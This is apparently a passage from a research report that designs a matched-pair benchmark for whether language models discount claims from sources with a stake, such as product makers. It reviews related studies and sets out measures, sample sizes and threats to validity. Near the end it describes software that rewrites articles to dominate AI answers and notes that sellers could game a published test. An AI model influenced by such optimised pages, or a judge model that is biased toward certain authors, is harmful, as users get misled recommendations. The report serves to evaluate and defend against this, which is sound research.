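Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, gave expert annotators 458 questions with an average of nine search results each. The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases, compatible partial answers in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five. Each category has a prescribed response, so with outdated information, for example, the model should prefer the newer source. The tested models usually answered accurately but often didn't respond in the prescribed way. They did much better when told to consider the type of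 conflict first.

None of the categories covers sources with a stake in the claim. An annotator could file a dispute between the maker and a laboratory under conflicting opinions or research. The prescribed response would then be a neutral summary, much like ConflictRAG's rule for opinions. A model that rightly gave the laboratory more weight would lose marks.

The five cases of misinformation also show how hard it is to find suitable false claims by searching. In a dataset of more than 1,000 examples, Jiang and colleagues found just 43 questions with at least three clearly truthful sources and one that disagreed. A test of whether models discount sources with a stake in the claim will therefore need pages written for the purpose.

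*Beyond Keywords* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CC-GSEO-Bench, a benchmark built for publishers that measures how much a page influences an answer. It has more than 1,000 articles and 5,000 questions. A language model scores each article on six measures, such as how prominently the answer cites it and how far it dominates the answer. A high score benefits the publisher whether or not the reader should believe the page. A developer could use the same measures to help readers by comparing the influence of two identical pages, one attributed to a product's maker and the other to a consumer group.

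### The closest tests of a stake

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* offers a good way to measure changes in belief. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were no better at favouring reliable sites.

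When the models had to rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with established reliability scores, and their changes in belief correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore misjudged some sites and did not fully act on their own judgements. A test of whether a model discounts sources with a stake in the claim should separate these two failures by asking the model who gains from the claim and measuring how much the claim changes its belief.

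*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) came closest to varying only a source's stake. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimate. In half the versions, the analyst added a sentence that revealed a stake, such as "Same model I built when I sourced them", to an otherwise identical message. The study also varied other factors, for a total of 2,304 conditions and over a million trials.

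The main results concern faulty statistics rather than this disclosure. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the analyst's message alone, it spotted an impossibly narrow margin of error every time. In the four-source chats, it gave the analyst's message almost the same weight whether the statistics were impossible (0.67) or valid (0.68), on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst. A model may likewise recognise an advertisement shown alone but still rely on it when it appears among ten search results.

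The disclosure sentence has weaknesses as a test of stakes. It mentions the analyst's earlier work, which could make him sound more experienced as well as less impartial. His estimate also always favors his interest, so the test includes no admissions against interest. And because the companies are invented, there are no true figures to show which estimates the model should have believed.

In tests by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. This shows how the tag affects purchases, but not whether it affects belief in any claim. Robinson and colleagues compared helpful and malicious advisers, but the advice changed along with the adviser's aim, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

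Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a score for choosing which pages to review and a test of answers, which they have not yet run. Reviewers rate a page from 0 to 1 on its stake in the query, how strongly it argues for one side, how well it hides its stake and how independent it looks. The score is the fourth root of the product of the four ratings, so one zero makes the score zero. An openly labelled sales page scores 0 because it hides nothing. That suits a search for hidden stakes, but a test of discounting must also include open sellers, because their boasts are weak evidence too.

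| Benchmark or experiment | Size | What it scores | How it treats a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourceBench, Jin and colleagues | 100 queries, 12 systems | Quality of cited pages | Mixes it with tone and openness |
| Verified Misguidance, Seo and colleagues | 11,200 questions, 10 models | Accuracy and suitability of citations | Uses fixed scores for types of page |
| DRAGged into CONFLICTS, Cattan and colleagues | 458 questions | Response to disagreement | Has no category for it |
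| CC-GSEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | Over 5,000 questions | Influence of a page | Ignores it |
| *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* | 4,248 questions, 13 models | Change in belief | Varies reliability instead |
| Pradhan and Goley | 2,304 conditions, 6 models | Weight given to one source | Adds a sentence that also changes other things |

### A matched-pair test

The missing test can start from a matched pair of conversations. In each, the developer asks the model how likely a made-up purifier is to work, gives it a short review to read, and records its estimate before and after. The review is the same in both conversations, except that the purifier's maker paid for it in one and a consumer group paid for it in the other. The conversations are separate because a model that saw both versions could guess what the test was about.

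As in the training data, the reviews should include boasts, admissions against interest and plain facts, with stakes stated, implied or hidden. For the boast "A works" and a starting belief of 0.50, the earlier examples give these right beliefs:

| What the model can see | Right belief |
|---|---|
| "A consumer group paid for this review" | 0.80 |
| "The maker of A paid for this review" | 0.52 |
| A link that makes payment by the maker 60% likely | 0.59 |
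| Nothing about payment, when 17.7% of such reviews are paid | 0.72 |

When the stake is hidden, the developer can only check whether the model's belief is near 0.72, the value after allowing for some hidden payments, or near 0.80, the value after assuming there are none. If the model can search, the developer can also put a company register in the results and record whether the model consults it.

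Matched pairs can't show whether discounting makes answers more accurate. In these pairs, as in the swapped copies used in training, the maker is right exactly as often as the consumer group, so a model that correctly discounted makers would be no more accurate on them.

Measuring accuracy therefore requires a second set of pages in which makers and testers are right at realistic rates. For half of this set, the model should see each page among several others and answer an ordinary question, such as which purifier to buy. A model that gives a careful probability when asked for one may still recommend the maker's product when asked an ordinary question.

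### Five measures

No single score is enough, because a model can do well on most of these measures for a bad reason.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a bad model could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | Compare beliefs after the two versions of a matched pair with the standard | Distrust everything companies say |
| Acceptance of false interested claims | Share of false claims from interested sources that the answer states as fact | Refuse to answer |
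| Over-discounting | Share of well-supported claims from interested sources that the answer rejects or leaves out | Believe everything |
| Reliance on interested sources | Share of contested claims in the answer that rest only on interested sources | Avoid contested claims |
| Telling the user | Share of claims from interested sources where the answer names the stake | Attach a warning to every source |

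A measure of over-discounting should count only cases where the model discounts a claim that deserves belief, such as a product's dimensions, an admission against the maker's interest, or a boast that an independent test confirms. A model that declines to repeat a maker's unsupported boast as fact has made no mistake, even if the boast is true.

Pradhan and Goley show why a developer should report acceptance and over-discounting together. When they told models to check that each source's statistics were consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave impossible statistics 0.15 less weight, but it also gave valid ones 0.17 less. Reporting acceptance alone would have made this look like an improvement. Pradhan and Goley conclude that none of their prompts made any model selective. That seems slightly too harsh, because a detailed checklist lowered GPT-5.4's weight on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on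 valid ones by only 0.04.

Reliance on interested sources can be measured as the share of an answer's contested claims that rest only on a source with a stake in them. A claim is contested if another page disputes it or a competitor would have reason to. Suppose an answer makes five contested claims about a product. Two cite only the maker's page, and a third cites only a newspaper that reprinted the maker's press release. Three of the five, or 60%, rest on the maker alone. Counting by website would give 40%, because the newspaper would be treated as an independent source.

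The last measure can build on a grading prompt in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), which sorts answers by whether they cite a source without reservation or place a caveat near it. The prompt counts "unverified" as a caveat, but that word doesn't tell the user that the product's maker wrote the page. A test of whether models disclose a source's stake should therefore require the answer to state the source's connection to the product. Zhou and Qian would check that this disclosure appears close to the claim it affects.

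*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) recommends a short note explaining that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim incorrect. It also recommends experiments on whether people understand such labels, since a model could disclose every stake in words that readers ignore or misread.

### A worked result

Suppose that after reading "A works", a model puts the probability that A works at 0.78 when the consumer group paid and 0.74 when the maker paid. Under the standard, these should be 0.80 and 0.52, so the model has discounted the maker's claim by 4 percentage points instead of 28.

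Percentage points are awkward for comparing items, because the same evidence moves a belief less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Log odds avoid this problem:

L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

In log odds, a piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the starting belief. The share of the required discount that the model has made is:

[L(0.78) − L(0.74)] / [L(0.80) − L(0.52)] = (1.27 − 1.05) / (1.39 − 0.08) = 0.22 / 1.31 ≈ 17%

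The model responds to the stake, or at least to the change of name, but makes only about a sixth of the adjustment it should. Its belief of 0.74 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.8 for the maker's claim, when the right ratio is about 1.1.

The 17% doesn't show whether each belief is sensible. A model that answered 0.50 for the consumer group and 0.445 for the maker would also score 17%, even though the consumer group's claim left its belief unchanged and it treated the maker's praise as evidence that the purifier doesn't work. Developers should therefore report both beliefs next to the percentage.

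An average discount of 17% across many pairs could come from a model that discounts slightly on every pair. It could also come from one that discounts fully on one pair in six, perhaps where the review contains the word "sponsored", and not at all on the rest. These two models need different training, and only the spread of the results would distinguish them.

The percentage is also undefined for claims that need no discount, because the formula would divide by a required discount of zero. If the model's belief in the filter's size falls from 0.99 to 0.90 when the maker states it, the model is over-discounting, but the percentage can't show this. For such claims, the developer should report only the difference in log odds, which is 2.4 here.

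Finally, the result depends on the belief assumed to be right after the maker's claim. If that were 0.62, as in the earlier example of less boastful makers, the same model would have made about a quarter of the required discount.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose the developer retrains the model and wants to know whether the 17% has risen. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of matched pairs is roughly:

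pairs = 7.85 × (s / d)²

Here *d* is the average change in the discount, in log odds, and *s* is the standard deviation of that change across pairs. Some of the variation comes from differences between products and texts, and some comes from the model giving different answers on different runs. Suppose the first source has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the second has a standard deviation of 1.2 for a single run. With ten runs per pair, *s* is √(0.7² + 1.2²/10), or about 0.8.

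| Change to detect | Pairs needed, with ten runs each |
|---|---|
| From 17% to 42% of the required discount | About 50 |
| From 17% to 27% | About 290 |
| From 17% to 22% | About 1,170 |

The two standard deviations are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with figures from a small trial. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many pairs, whatever the standard deviations are.

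Running each pair more times reduces the number of pairs needed, but only up to a point. In this example, detecting a rise of ten points would take about 890 pairs with one run each, 290 with ten runs each, and about 225 with unlimited runs. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an experiment on language models as graders, likewise reports little value in evaluating the same text more than 12 times.

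Pairs must also differ in more than the product's name. If a developer made ten pairs from each template, and the results within a template had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need 2.8 times as many pairs to be as precise as one with independent pairs. Small tests are particularly vulnerable to a lack of variety. Robinson and colleagues had only four tasks in their web navigation test, so a single odd website could shift the result by up to 25 percentage points.

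Yes-or-no measures need large samples too. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in how often a model accepts false claims takes about 385 false claims before training and another 385 after it. Using the same claims both times usually reduces that number.

### Threats to validity

*Known brands.* If a model has read thousands of reviews of a famous purifier, one more may barely change its answer, whoever paid for it. Testing with invented products avoids this problem. Li and colleagues similarly used 568 invented company facts so that no model could answer from memory. As in training, makers and testers should share the invented names equally.

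Once researchers publish invented products, later models may see them in training. Chu and Hou released their fictional brands exactly as they had used them, which helps others check the work but creates this risk. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some products unpublished. Results on invented products may not hold for real ones, so the test should also include a smaller set of real products with laboratory measurements.

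Jin and colleagues, Seo and colleagues and *NewsBench* each used one language model as the main judge. Seo and colleagues' judge agreed well with people on 200 samples for each part of their scoring. This agreement supports the judge's general accuracy but doesn't rule out a bias it shares with the models it grades, such as trust in confident technical prose.

*Same Text, Different Filename* shows that changing only the named author can change a judge model's score. When identical texts carried different authors' names, Anthropic's model gave texts labelled as a rival's work 0.28 points more on average, and Google's gave them 0.18 points less. For a text about chess, Anthropic's model added 0.77 points. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises research finding that judge models can also recognise and prefer their own writing.

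Much of the matched-pair test needs no judge, because the model states a probability and the developer knows the right answer. When a judge has to read free text, it should not see which model wrote the answer. It also doesn't need to know who paid for the source to decide whether an answer states a claim as fact. Judges from different companies should grade all of these answers, and people who don't know which condition each answer came from should grade a sample of them.

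If only the maker's version has a payment sentence, a model could respond to the extra sentence instead of the stake. Both versions should therefore have a payment sentence of the same length in the same place. A third version can say that a toaster company with no connection to purifiers paid for the review. The model's belief in the claim should be about the same for this version as for the consumer group's, and a large drop would show that the model is reacting to the word "paid".

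A model might also memorise the wording of disclosures during training. Zhou and Qian recommend testing on websites and disclosure templates that the system has not seen. Even then, a model may treat a question about belief as a test, which is another reason to include ordinary shopping questions.

A search engine may return different pages when a developer retests a model after retraining it. Zhou and Qian propose saving the candidate pages once and giving every version of the system the same set in the same order. Searching again after filtering out some pages would mix the effect of the filter with changes in the search results.

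Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the addresses their models had cited, and forums were especially likely to block downloads. A test built from saved pages could therefore include too few pages by independent owners and too many by companies. A smaller test on live pages can check whether the results hold outside the archive.

Chen and colleagues built software that repeatedly rewrites an article and scores its influence on AI answers. The average score for how far an article dominates the answer rose from 4.88 to 8.82, and the share of queries on which the article passed their threshold rose from 17% to 99%. The software used the same six measures as the benchmark, so part of this gain may come from tailoring articles to those measures. Sellers could rewrite their pages the same way to pass a published test of whether a source has a stake in the claim.

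The developer can try this first by having software rewrite the makers' reviews to be as influential as possible without changing any facts, and then repeating the test. If the rewriting adds no evidence, the right belief is still 0.52. The consumer group's reviews should be rewritten in the same way, because otherwise the developer couldn't tell whether the model had become worse at discounting or preferred the new style. Some rewritten pages should also admit a trivial flaw, such as a short power cord, to check that the model doesn't trust the boast more because of it.
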